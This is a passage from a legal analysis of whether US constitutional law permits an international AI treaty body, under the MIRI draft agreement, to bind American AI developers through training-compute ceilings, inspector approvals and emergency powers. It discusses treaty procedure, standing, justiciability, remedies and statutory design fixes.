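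A court could instead prohibit such delegations, because international officials are not appointed under the Appointments Clause and federal judges cannot correct an international tribunal's decisions. McGinnis thinks such a ban would end binding delegation in practice. It would be impractical for dozens of countries to put the same official through their own confirmation procedures, and governments create international tribunals so that no single country's courts can make the final decision.

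Governments would then have to rely on pressure. For example, the World Trade Organization lets a country that wins a dispute raise tariffs on the loser's goods. The winner picks products whose exporters have political influence, and those exporters lobby their own government to comply. McGinnis doubts that this would work as well outside trade. Exporters tolerate the risk in a trade agreement because they gain access to foreign markets. American soybean farmers would gain much less from an AI agreement that let China raise tariffs on their crops whenever an American company trained too large a model.

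The opposite rule would permit every such delegation, on the theory that international officials act under international law and hold no American office. Congress could then give a foreign regulator power over AI companies by ordinary statute. McGinnis objects that this rule takes no account of how hard it is to hold those officials accountable, and that it gives other governments no reason to design better institutions.

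McGinnis prefers to allow binding delegation only by treaty. Courts could also require a clear statement, so that senators would have to vote on a text that openly gave the international body power over Americans.

### The case for requiring a treaty

McGinnis's historical argument starts with the Articles of Confederation, the treaty that joined the thirteen sovereign states before the Constitution. The Articles created a common authority with direct power. That authority was the last resort in boundary disputes between states, and James Madison noted that its courts-martial could impose the death penalty. Opponents could have objected that the Articles bypassed the state constitutions' rules on officers and judges. McGinnis infers that the founding generation thought a power to make treaties included a power to join such arrangements.

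The debate over the Jay Treaty supports him more directly. Congressman John Page of Virginia complained that one of the treaty's commissions would be "a kind of supreme court of appeals" with powers unknown to American law. Hamilton had already answered this sort of complaint by arguing that the treaty power covered every kind of agreement usual among nations, and that the country had used it under the Articles to set up tribunals its constitutions did not provide for. He added that the Constitution had "carefully guarded" this broad power by requiring two thirds of the Senate to agree. This goes further than his argument that the commissioners were arbitrators, because if the treaty power itself authorises a tribunal, it doesn't matter whether its members would otherwise count as officers or judges.

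McGinnis also thinks Congress cannot give a treaty domestic force after the Senate has approved it. Suppose the Senate approved the MIRI agreement as a set of promises between governments, and Congress then passed an act binding companies to whatever ceiling the Director-General had most recently set. McGinnis would regard the act as a way around the two-thirds vote. Congress could still enact a particular ceiling once the body had announced it, because members would know what they were voting for.

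This part of McGinnis's theory is hard to reconcile with existing law. *Missouri v. Holland* let Congress implement a treaty by statute even where it might otherwise have lacked the power. The Supreme Court has not overruled that decision, and McGinnis has to argue that it was wrong. His theory would also make an AI agreement awkward to enforce. The treaty itself would have to give each new ceiling the force of law, and Congress would probably still have to pass a statute to punish anyone who exceeded it.

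McGinnis argues on policy grounds that requiring a two-thirds vote at the start can make up for weaker control later. Voters have little influence over an official who works in Geneva and answers to many governments, a problem he calls the democratic deficit. He also worries about agency costs, the losses that occur when officials pursue their own aims instead of those of the people who gave them power. International officials may want to enlarge their organisation's role, and interest groups may get sympathetic people appointed while the public is not watching. Members of Congress may overlook these losses because delegation lets them avoid blame. A two-thirds vote usually needs support from both parties, so he expects it to screen out delegations that bring little benefit.

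He does not think the extra difficulty would be enormous. An ordinary bill can already need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority of senators can delay a vote by filibuster. He also hopes other governments would offer better institutions to win American consent, such as a council of member states that could overrule an official. The MIRI draft already lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions.

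McGinnis takes especially seriously the policy objection that Americans' distrust of foreign control might make politicians careful about delegating power even without a two-thirds rule. He answers that politicians can often present a delegation as protection against foreigners. The example of an AI agreement supports his answer, since its supporters could talk about stopping dangerous Chinese models and say little about Chinese inspectors in Texas.

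### Would both houses be a better safeguard?

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about procedure, that the United States should make more agreements by congressional-executive agreement. She argues that a country exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to delegate power, and that it remains free from outside control as long as it can withdraw. But consent is less reassuring if the people who give it are not the ones who normally make the law. The United States is unusual among democracies in leaving one house of its legislature out of treaty-making, so a President and 67 senators could use an international body to impose a policy that the House of Representatives would have rejected.

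McGinnis replies that the Constitution often requires more than a simple majority, and that what matters is whether the higher threshold produces better decisions. He also expects a treaty to last longer than an agreement passed by one party alone. Both points have some merit, but neither justifies denying the House a vote on a body that will make rules for American companies.

Hathaway's *Presidential Power over International Law* criticises congressional-executive agreements that Congress authorises in advance and then leaves to the President. These agreements make up about 80% of American international legal commitments. Congress has often granted the authority in vague terms and finds it hard to take back. If Congress told the President to negotiate "appropriate limits on AI training" and never voted on the result, the President could pass that vague power to an international body. Hathaway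 wants both houses to approve more agreements after the President has negotiated them. She argues that this can strengthen American negotiators, who can refuse a concession by saying that Congress would reject it.

### Is foreign authority over Americans a constitutional problem at all?

In *The new confederalism*, Golove questions an assumption behind much of the opposition to international delegation, that only officials who answer to American voters, directly or indirectly, may exercise governmental authority over Americans. He calls this the principle of exclusive national democracy and does not find it in the Constitution's text. In his view, the Appointments Clause and the limits on delegation mainly divide power among the branches of the federal government, so they offer little guidance on how the United States may cooperate with other countries.

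Golove also argues that the founders distinguished between joining a confederation and creating a new government. Most states had approved the Articles through their legislatures alone, while the Constitution needed the approval of special conventions elected by the people. The Confederation Congress considered joining a confederation with friendly European powers and expressed no doubt that it could join one. McGinnis draws on this history too, but concludes that only a treaty can give an international body this kind of power.

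The history is good evidence that the founders did not think sharing power with foreigners was impossible in principle. It helps a court less with the particular rules an AI body might break, because the Articles had no separate President, and the current Supreme Court cares a great deal about the President's control over people who enforce federal law. Golove is not an originalist and does not think the founders' views should settle the matter today.

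Edward Swaine also defends delegation on grounds separate from his doubts about the difference between international and domestic obligations, which McGinnis disputed. He accepts that giving power to an international body differs from ordinary lawmaking, because no single country controls the body and the commitment is hard to undo. But he thinks this can serve one purpose of federalism, which is to divide power so that the national government does not hold too much. McGinnis answers that federalism works partly through competition between governments, which international rules usually reduce. An AI agreement would reduce it deliberately, because a common training ceiling works only if developers cannot avoid it by moving abroad. The agreement would limit what Washington could decide alone, as Swaine expects, but it would also require Washington to supervise private companies much more closely.

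Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, think critics exaggerate how much power governments have given away. They examined the examples critics cite most often and found few substantial transfers of rulemaking power. The main exceptions were the European Union and the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Other bodies usually dealt with narrow technical matters, acted by consensus even when their rules allowed a vote, or let members object or withdraw. They also discuss Barbara Koremenos's study of nearly 100 agreements, which found none that let an outside body make rules beyond those in the agreement and seven that let the member states do so together.

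McGinnis notes that they omit the NAFTA panels and that a problem can deserve attention before it becomes common. The MIRI draft supports his second point, since it would give an international body power over a major industry and make withdrawal extremely difficult. If earlier delegations were acceptable because they were narrow and easy to leave, they are poor precedents for this one.

### Can two thirds of the Senate cure a constitutional defect?

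The Supreme Court has never held that Senate consent exempts a treaty from the Appointments Clause or the nondelegation doctrine. *Missouri v. Holland* helps McGinnis because it suggests that treaties can cover subjects outside Congress's listed powers. But power over more subjects does not necessarily include power to ignore the rules on who may make or enforce the law. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four justices wrote that no international agreement could give any branch power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". McGinnis reads the case as protecting the Bill of Rights, though the justices' words were broader.

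The Court also said in *Free Enterprise Fund* that the separation of powers does not depend on whether the branch that loses power approves. This makes it harder to argue that the Senate's two-thirds vote for a treaty can cure a constitutional defect in it.

In the methyl bromide case, Judge Randolph had constitutional doubts about giving legal force to later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members, even though the Senate had consented to the Protocol as a treaty.

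The Senate's consent to a treaty probably helps most against an appointments objection. The President and Senate normally fill senior federal offices together, and by approving the MIRI treaty they would approve the Director-General's job and its powers. But they would not approve the person who holds it, and Hamilton expected voters to judge the President and Senate partly on the people they chose.

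The Senate's consent alone is less helpful against a nondelegation objection. Article I gives legislative power to both houses, so a treaty that let an international body write rules for American companies would bypass the House. McGinnis could answer that the Constitution already makes treaties supreme law without a vote in the House. But that answer is weaker when a treaty delegates the power to write rules, because senators would vote before anyone had written them.

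A treaty followed by a detailed implementing act would give both houses a vote and satisfy more critics than either would alone, but it would not satisfy a judge who thinks the Constitution forbids the delegation regardless of procedure.

### Changes made after the vote

Even if Congress studied an AI agreement closely before approving it, others could later change the text. Hathaway discusses what the law professor Curtis Bradley calls "unratified treaty amendments", which take effect without each country ratifying them. Many technical treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every member that does not object by a deadline. Guzman and Landsidle see little threat in this, because a country that objects is not bound.

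Under the international rules on pollution from ships, the duties of people in the United States can change when governments do not object. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers a convention called MARPOL. A two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can change one of its technical appendices. The change counts as accepted after at least ten months unless a third of the parties object, or unless parties whose merchant fleets together make up half the world's tonnage object. It takes effect six months later, except in countries that have declared that they do not accept it.

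Congress made it a crime to knowingly violate MARPOL. It also let the Secretary of State respond to proposed changes to most of the technical annexes without returning to the Senate. In 2010, at the request of the United States and Canada, the IMO approved a zone off their coasts where ships must burn cleaner fuel. Alaska, which receives many of its goods by sea, sued, arguing that the Senate had never approved the zone. A federal district court dismissed the suit in 2013.

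An American official could have kept that change from binding the United States, so voters at least had someone to blame. But an official attracts less attention by letting a deadline pass than by signing a new rule.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members less protection against changes to its lists of chemicals. A member proposes a change, and the Executive Council recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council favours the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes. If a member objects, the full conference of member states decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. The change normally takes effect 180 days after its approval is announced, even for countries that voted against it. By contrast, a single negative vote can block a formal amendment to the convention.

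In November 2019 the conference changed the lists for the first time, adding the Novichok nerve agents after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, the year before. It acted by consensus, and the United States had helped to propose the change. The change had little effect on American criminal law, because the 1998 implementing act already prohibited keeping any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The lists mainly affect which plants must report their activities and admit inspectors. The Commerce Department reproduces them in its regulations, which it must amend when the lists change.

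When the Senate consented to the convention in 1997, it required the President to submit any formal amendment for another two-thirds vote. For an addition to the chemical lists, it asked only for notice, a report on the likely effects on American industry, and consultation about whether to object.

Guzman and Landsidle found a similar power in the model agreement for nuclear inspections. A majority of the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, can change the lists of activities and equipment that countries must report. They accept that this is a real delegation but are not alarmed, because it mostly concerns reporting and leaves room for a national security exception.

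### Does one consent cover every later training threshold?

Lowering a training-compute threshold would have much greater effects than adding Novichoks to a list of controlled chemicals, even though both could look like ordinary changes to a technical annex. The Novichok listing disrupted almost no legitimate business, while a lower threshold could prohibit work that a company had lawfully begun.

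Hathaway explains that governments cannot object to an international body's decision merely because it surprises them, since they often create such a body to respond to circumstances they cannot foresee. But their original consent is a much weaker justification if the body makes wildly different decisions from those they expected, or claims powers they never meant to give. She cites the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, although the founding treaty said neither.

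Suppose the Senate approves a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and a procedure for lowering it as algorithms improve. It would be fair to say that the senators had accepted a later reduction to 10^23, but a reduction to 10^20 would be very different. If 16 H100 chips take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, a single chip could reach 10^20 in little more than a day. The senators would have authorised a ban that reached small university laboratories, even though they meant to regulate a few frontier developers.

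The American veto would not remove this difficulty, because a President who wanted a much lower ceiling than Congress had expected could let the change take effect without asking either house. The Senate could guard against this by borrowing from its approach to chemical weapons. It could treat reductions within an agreed range as technical changes and require a new vote on any ceiling below that range.

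These precedents offer little support for the Director-General's emergency power. A change to a MARPOL appendix takes at least 16 months to come into force, and a new entry on the chemical lists normally takes effect about six months after approval, so American officials have time to respond. They would have no time to respond to an emergency ceiling that a US statute made binding immediately.

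## Who could challenge the arrangement, and would a court decide?

If an emergency ceiling forced an American company to stop a training run halfway through, the company would probably sue in federal court within days. Before considering any objection to the international body's power, a judge would decide whether the company is entitled to sue and whether the dispute belongs in court.

### Why courts have ruled so rarely

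Few Americans have had both a reason and a right to challenge an international delegation. If a body's decisions bind only the government, no private person has lost a legal right. If the decisions reach private conduct, as the chemical-weapons lists do, they usually place little burden on lawful businesses. Agreements between governments ended the lumber producers' suits over the trade panels, and the D.C. Circuit avoided the constitutional question about methyl bromide by reading the statute narrowly.

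An AI statute that made the body's decisions binding would remove most of these obstacles. The company's losses would be large and immediate, and if the statute were clear, a judge could not interpret it in a way that avoided the constitutional question. The government might still end a case by getting the company permission to train, but under the MIRI draft the government would need China's cooperation to do so, and another developer could soon bring the same claim.

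An emergency ceiling that lapses after thirty days would probably expire before a court ruled. Courts normally dismiss a case once the challenged measure has ended, but they make an exception if the measure is too brief to litigate and the same party is likely to face it again. A frontier developer could argue that this exception applies, especially after a second emergency.

Some developers would rather not sue. They would need the Commerce Department's goodwill for their next licence, and a ceiling that also held back their rivals might suit them. But a single company that objected could bring a case.

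### Who may sue

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably relieve. The Supreme Court added that there is ordinarily little question about standing when the government is regulating the plaintiff itself, such as a company that cannot lawfully train its model.

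The company would not have to break the law before suing. In the Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), an accounting firm sued after the board had inspected it, criticised its auditing and opened an investigation. The government suggested that the firm could defy a request for documents, incur a penalty and then challenge it. The Court answered that it does not normally make plaintiffs "bet the farm" to test a law. If prosecutors charged a company with illegal training, the company could raise the same structural objections in its defence. In 2011 the Court let Carol Anne Bond, charged under the chemical weapons statute, argue that Congress had intruded on the states' powers.

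The company also would not always have to wait for a final decision before suing. In *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), a maker of police equipment and an accountant each faced proceedings before a federal agency's own judge. Both claimed that these judges were too well protected from dismissal. Federal law let them challenge an agency's final order in an appeals court, but they sued in district court before the agencies had issued final orders. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suits to go ahead, because going through an illegitimate proceeding is a "here-and-now injury" that a later appeal cannot undo. It did not decide whether the proceedings were illegitimate.

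A developer could use *Axon* to object to a foreign inspector before the inspector reached a decision. A complaint that the inspector had misread the developer's code would have to go through the ordinary appeal. Congress could expressly send constitutional claims to one court, as it did for the trade panels. *Axon* would not prevent this, because it concerned only what two older statutes implied.

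A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone and the case fits the association's purpose. A developer could therefore avoid suing in its own name, but the association would generally have to identify a member that the rule has harmed. Suppliers might also be able to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's emissions rules for cars because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales. Nvidia could similarly argue that a lower training ceiling would reduce sales of its chips.

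A member of Congress would find it much harder to challenge the arrangement. Six members who had voted against the Line Item Veto Act sued to overturn it, and in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Court held that a general loss of legislative power was too abstract an injury. The next year, New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers successfully challenged the same act after President Clinton had used it to cancel benefits they expected. A senator who thought the AI agreement needed a two-thirds vote would probably fail as the six members did, even if a developer could later win on the same argument.

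An ordinary citizen has the weakest claim to standing. Wanting the government to obey the Constitution is not enough, because everyone shares that interest. When unions, a nonprofit and individual voters sued over NAFTA, the trial court dismissed the voters' claims for lack of standing.

### Could a judge call it a political question?

The government would next argue that the case raises a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. Its best precedent is the NAFTA suit, *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States*, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2001. The House had approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38. The plaintiffs argued that NAFTA was a treaty and was therefore void, because the Senate vote fell short of the two thirds a treaty requires.

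The appeals court accepted that the unions had standing, since their members had plausibly lost jobs and wages because of NAFTA, but it refused to decide whether the agreement had to be a treaty. It reasoned that the Constitution does not define "treaty" and gives Congress power over foreign commerce. The unions argued that "major and significant" agreements need the Senate's two-thirds vote, but they offered no way to tell which agreements qualify. The judges also feared that a ruling against NAFTA would cast doubt on every major trade agreement of the previous fifty years, and they noted that no senator had objected to the procedure. The Supreme Court declined to review the case.

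The Eleventh Circuit's NAFTA ruling relied heavily on *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent, and members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on a reason. Four justices considered it a political question because the Constitution does not specify how treaties end. Justice Lewis Powell thought judges could answer such a question, but only after Congress and the President had actually confronted each other. Lederman, in *11th Circuit declines to rewrite 20th century world history*, criticises the NAFTA ruling for relying on "rather weak precedent". That description is fair, since only four justices joined the political-question opinion.

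The Supreme Court has since made the argument harder to win. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to do this for a boy named Menachem Zivotofsky because the United States took no position on who owned the city. Lower courts called the dispute a political question, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the courts had to decide whether the statute was constitutional, not settle the status of Jerusalem. Ruling on a statute's constitutionality is ordinary work for a court, even when the statute affects foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* concludes that the decision appears to narrow the doctrine and encourage courts to decide more claims based on statutes.

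Zivotofsky eventually lost because in 2015 the Court held that the passport law intruded on the President's power to recognise foreign governments. A developer could likewise get a court to hear its case and then lose because the judge deferred to the President about China.

The political question doctrine still bars some claims. In *Almond Bros. Lumber Co. v. United States*, a lumber company sued over the 2006 softwood agreement with Canada, and the Court of International Trade held that one of the claims was a political question. The court dismissed the whole complaint for failing to state a valid claim.

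A developer's chances would therefore depend on what it argued. If it argued only that the AI agreement should have been a treaty, the government could cite the NAFTA case, and courts might not enforce McGinnis's treaty-only rule. The developer could answer that the Eleventh Circuit was ruling on commercial agreements, while a pact to prevent superintelligence is mainly about security. That might not help, because judges also hesitate to interfere in security matters.

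Courts are much more likely to decide objections about appointments, lawmaking and judicial power, because they have tests for all of them. The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged that the Supreme Court had defined an "officer", but distinguished those cases because they did not concern foreign policy. That distinction is weaker after *Zivotofsky*. The Eleventh Circuit also said that judges have a duty to strike down international agreements that violate the Constitution's express terms. The tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* is further evidence that the current justices will decide a regulated company's case despite warnings about diplomatic consequences.

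### Whom would the company sue?

The company could not easily sue the international body. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives such bodies the same immunity from suit as foreign governments if the United States participates in them and the President has designated them for protection. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but foreign governments have since lost it for commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States.

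In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), farmers and fishermen in India sued a Washington-based development bank that had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant. They said the plant had polluted their land and water. The bank claimed the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court held that international organisations have only as much immunity as foreign governments have today, so people may be able to sue them over commercial activity. The plaintiffs still lost in 2021, when the D.C. Circuit found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

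*Jam* would not help a developer much, because refusing permission to train is regulation, which immunity still protects. The MAGIC consortium might be more exposed if it sold access to its models. The 1945 Act also shields a body's officials, and foreign governments' representatives to it, for their official acts. The President can reduce a body's immunity, but its charter could grant more than the Act does, and China would probably insist on that.

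The company would instead sue the American officials who enforce the body's decisions, such as the Secretary of Commerce. Courts can order federal officials to stop acting unconstitutionally, though they are very reluctant to give orders to the President. In the NAFTA case, the government argued that a ruling would achieve nothing because only the President could withdraw from the agreement. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument because a court could order the President's subordinates to stop applying the agreement, which was enough for standing.

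Suing American officials may not work, however, when the relief sought also depends on a foreign government. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit found that the Tampa Chamber of Commerce lacked standing to challenge an agreement limiting flights between the United States and Britain, because Britain might not have allowed more flights even without the agreement. A developer would need no foreign permission once the domestic ban was gone, unless the Council had physical control of the developer's chips. If the Council had already disabled them remotely, a court order to the Commerce Department would not turn them back on.

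### What could a court order?

A developer's win would not necessarily invalidate the whole scheme. Courts prefer severance, removing the unconstitutional part of a statute and leaving the rest in force. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the justices struck down the board members' protection from dismissal but let the board continue. They did so even though Congress had not included a clause saying that the rest of the law should survive, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals* points out.

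In *Arthrex*, the patent case, the Court added the missing supervision by refusing to enforce the statutory words that had prevented it. It then sent the case back so that the official filling in as director of the Patent Office could decide whether to rehear it. That official declined, so Arthrex lost its patent even though the Court had accepted its constitutional argument.

If Congress had written a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP into the statute and added that the ceiling would follow the technical body's later changes, a judge could easily sever the addition and leave the original figure. The Chinese inspector's power to refuse a run is harder to sever because the inspector has no American superior, whereas the patent judges already worked in an agency with a Senate-confirmed head. If the statute put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of licensing, a court might hold that the inspector's refusal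 has no effect until the Secretary adopts it.

The judge would also have to decide whether Congress would have wanted what remained of the law. The government would say that Congress considered large training runs dangerous and would have restricted them anyway. The company would say that Congress accepted limits on American developers only because China accepted the same limits, and that China might stop admitting American inspectors once Chinese inspectors had lost their power. If the judge agreed with the company, the judge could strike down the whole licensing requirement.

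The remedy would also depend on the defect. If an improperly appointed officer decided a case, a court may order a new proceeding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The accountant in *Axon* had already received one for that reason. In *Buckley*, however, the Court treated the improperly appointed election commission's past acts as valid and initially gave Congress thirty days to fix the appointments before the commission lost its powers. If the defect is instead an official's protection from dismissal, the challenger must show that the protection caused harm, because the Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that it does not automatically cancel what a properly appointed official has done.

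An early victory might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the case. It left open whether judges can cancel an agency's rule for everyone.

### What the United States would still owe

If a court struck down the body's power over American companies, the United States would still be bound by its promises to other governments. Under international law, a country that broke its own rules when it joined a treaty can escape the treaty on that ground only if the violation was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important. A violation here would hardly have been obvious to other governments, since American scholars have argued for decades about whether this kind of delegation is constitutional.

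Texas executed José Ernesto Medellín in August 2008, a few months after the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Medellín*. The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to prevent the execution while a further case was pending, and in January 2009 it held that the United States had breached its legal duties by failing to do so. Mexico had little means of enforcing that judgment.

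If an American court removed only the Chinese inspector's power to refuse a run, the United States could still keep its promise. The Commerce Department could consider each refusal and normally adopt it, if the statute gave it grounds to. But China could no longer be certain that its refusal would stop the run.

If a court struck down the whole licensing requirement, the government might have no legal means of stopping a training run that it had promised to prevent. That would be dangerous under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which defines development that exceeds the training limits without the technical body's authorisation as development that "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The definition contains no exception for a run that a domestic court has allowed.

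That presumption matters because Article XII lets a single government take protective actions against such development. Except in an emergency, the government should normally try measures such as sanctions first, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The other parties agree not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. A judgment letting a company train in Texas could therefore give China grounds, under an agreement the United States had signed, to sabotage the data centre. A judge who understood this would have good reason to follow *Buckley* and give Congress time to pass a replacement before the ruling took effect.

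## How could an agreement be designed to survive a challenge?

A company would have much less to challenge in court if an American official gave every order that bound it. Following a single training run through the MIRI draft shows how much the drafters would have to change and what China would lose if they did.

Suppose a company in Texas wants to train a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the draft's ceiling of 10^24 but thirty times the level at which a run needs approval. The model has to be new because the draft bans further training of existing models above 10^23. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100 H100 chips would finish this run in about five weeks. Suppose also that Congress has made it a crime to train without the approvals the agreement requires or above whatever ceiling is in force.

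### The Chinese inspector refuses

If the American inspector approves the run in writing but the Chinese inspector does not, the company cannot lawfully start. The company's best argument is that a foreign official is applying a US statute and no American agency can correct the result. To accept this, a court would have to extend the private nondelegation doctrine to a foreign government's official, or find a similar rule in Article II. No court appears to have done either. But the reasons courts give for requiring supervision apply closely here, so the company would probably win.

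Its other objections vary in strength. The Appointments Clause may not apply to someone who holds a Chinese office. The ordinary nondelegation argument is stronger, because Congress would have given no guidance on when the inspector may refuse a run that uses only approved techniques. Article III would matter only if the statute also kept the company out of federal court.

The American veto on the Executive Council does not help the company, because it does not cover the inspector's decision. Even if it covered that decision, the company would still lack China's signature, which an American veto cannot supply. The technical body may grant exceptions, including a presumption in favour of runs of this size, but that presumption would cover only the body's own approval, and China could veto it.

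### The ceiling falls during the run

Now suppose that both inspectors approved the run. On the twentieth day, when the company has used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 10^23 for thirty days, which immediately makes it a crime to continue the run.

Here the company would mainly argue that Congress has given away its power to make law. The draft's only condition for an emergency change is that inaction would pose a security risk. Read together with the agreement's purpose, that might be enough guidance for a federal agency. But the Director-General does not run a federal agency, and the new ceiling takes effect before any federal agency can review it. This objection is therefore strong too. The Appointments Clause claim is again uncertain.

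The veto helps more in this case, because blocking the new ceiling would bring back the old one. If the American representative could use it on the first day, the government could argue that a US official had chosen to let the new ceiling stand. Even then, the representative could only accept or reject the Director-General's figure, whereas the coal commission that the Supreme Court approved in 1940 could also modify the producers' proposals. If the veto works only after thirty days, as the draft may mean, it comes too late to protect a five-week run.

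Article IV adds a further difficulty because it requires a government that discovers a run above the threshold to halt it, and allows the run to resume only with the technical body's approval. Even if the emergency ceiling lapsed or the United States vetoed it, the company might still need that approval to restart, and the veto could not supply it.

### The draft clause by clause

The table applies the same test to the draft's main powers, assuming in each case that a US statute automatically enforces the decision.

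| Power | Does the US veto help? | Main objection | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training ceilings | No need | Very little, since Congress knows the figures | Copy them into the statute |
| Inspectors' approval of a run | No | A foreign official controls a company without American supervision | Commerce decides after hearing the inspector |
| Emergency ceilings | Perhaps not for thirty days | An outside body makes law | Commerce adopts each change, within limits set by Congress |
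| Pauses of a run or class of runs | Yes, after the pause begins | The pause takes effect before any American reviews it | A short Commerce order, with quick court review |
| Approved techniques and restricted research | Yes, for changes | An outside body defines a crime | Commerce publishes each change as a rule before penalties apply |
| Orders to switch off unverifiable chips | Yes | The body can close a data centre | Commerce confirms the finding first |
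| Sales of chip-making equipment | No | China can stop a sale inside the United States | Commerce licenses domestic sales |
| Amendments to the agreement | Yes | One American official can change what Congress approved | No domestic effect until Congress agrees |
| Complaints between governments | Yes, if findings need consensus | Very little while companies take no part | None |

Article VI requires the Council's consensus for any transfer of AI chip-making equipment, including transfers within one country. China could therefore stop an American toolmaker from supplying a factory in Arizona, even if the United States voted to allow it.

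### Let an American agency give the order

The most useful fix is to let the Commerce Department decide. The Chinese inspector would examine the code and data and file a written opinion. Commerce would consider the opinion, then grant or refuse a licence and give its reasons. Only Commerce's order would bind the company. For a new ceiling, the Director-General would send Commerce a proposed figure and the evidence for it.

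This answers the appointments objection, because a Senate-confirmed Secretary is responsible for the decision and the inspector only advises, which courts allow outsiders to do. American law already makes some businesses depend on an inspector's presence. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for monitoring data centres. Meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are on site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But all of those inspectors work for the US government, so the examples support using American inspectors much better than Chinese ones.

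Congress would still have to give Commerce an intelligible principle. The company might also argue that combining a broad statute with foreign advice is unconstitutional even if neither is alone. The Fifth Circuit used similar reasoning against the FCC's telephone subsidies, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it. The Court explained that the limits on delegating to agencies and to private bodies address different problems, so a law that respects both limits is not invalid just because it comes close to each.

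The agreement would also have to change, because under the present draft a run without the Chinese inspector's approval breaches Article IV regardless of what Commerce has decided.

### How automatic may the approval be?

China would want Commerce to follow the inspector nearly every time. *Consumers' Research* gives drafters some room to arrange that. The FCC's quarterly charge is "deemed approved" if the agency makes no further changes within 14 days. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's view that an agency's consent is enough "regardless of how freely given." An AI statute could likewise treat the inspector's refusal as Commerce's own unless Commerce decided otherwise within 14 days.

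However, the FCC reviews the private company's projections, and revises them if necessary, before it publishes the charge and the 14 days begin. A statute that relied on silence alone would go further than the arrangement the Court upheld. A safer statute would require Commerce to review the inspector's opinion and publish a proposed decision before the waiting period began.

A more serious doubt arises if the law compels Commerce to agree, because an official who must sign every decision cannot meaningfully consent. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes the Sixth Circuit's 2023 rule that a private body may not hold "full discretion over any regulations." A Secretary who "shall" adopt the inspector's decision would have no more choice than the FTC had before Congress amended the horseracing law.

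Drafters could avoid this by putting the obligation in the agreement rather than the statute. The United States would promise China that Commerce would normally follow the inspector, while the statute would provide only that Commerce "may" do so. As in *Medellín*, the promise would bind the country internationally but American courts could not enforce it, so Commerce could still license the run under American law. The company could argue that Commerce's discretion existed only on paper, but that argument would be hard to win after *Consumers' Research*.

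### Confirm the American representative

If the President nominated the American member of the Executive Council and the Senate confirmed the choice, voters would know whom to hold responsible for using the veto or failing to use it. Under *Slaughter*, the President could probably also dismiss the representative at will. Appointing the representative this way would strengthen the government's case on the emergency ceiling, provided the representative could veto the ceiling on the first day. It would not help with the refused run, because the American representative could not sign on China's behalf.

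Confirmation also would not give the representative power to legislate, so the statute should provide that the Council's amendments to the agreement have no effect on companies until Congress approves them.

### Fix the numbers in a statute

Congress could write the thresholds into law and let only American institutions change them. Fixed figures are common in arms control. Scher and colleagues mention a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships its members had to scrap. With a statutory threshold of 10^24, the Director-General's emergency change would have no effect in Texas, and the company could finish its run. But the Chinese inspector could still refuse approval, since the threshold determines only which runs need it.

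A fixed ceiling becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Congress could address this without delegating anything by writing a schedule into the act that cuts the ceiling to a third of its previous level each year, in line with the estimate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. The ceiling would be 10^24 in the first year, about 3.3 × 10^23 in the second and 1.1 × 10^23 in the third. The company's run would be lawful in the first two years and illegal in the third, and anyone could work that out on the day the act passed. But if progress sped up or slowed down, only Congress could correct the schedule.

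### Make the ban depend on a stated fact

To allow for surprises, Congress could provide that the ceiling falls when the international body finds a particular fact. McGinnis illustrates the limits of this approach with bailouts. Congress may let the President rescue certain companies if interest rates pass a certain level, but not on the condition that the presidents of certain banks first declare the rescue to be in the public interest. A change in interest rates is an event in the world, while the bankers' declaration is a use of power by people the President does not control.

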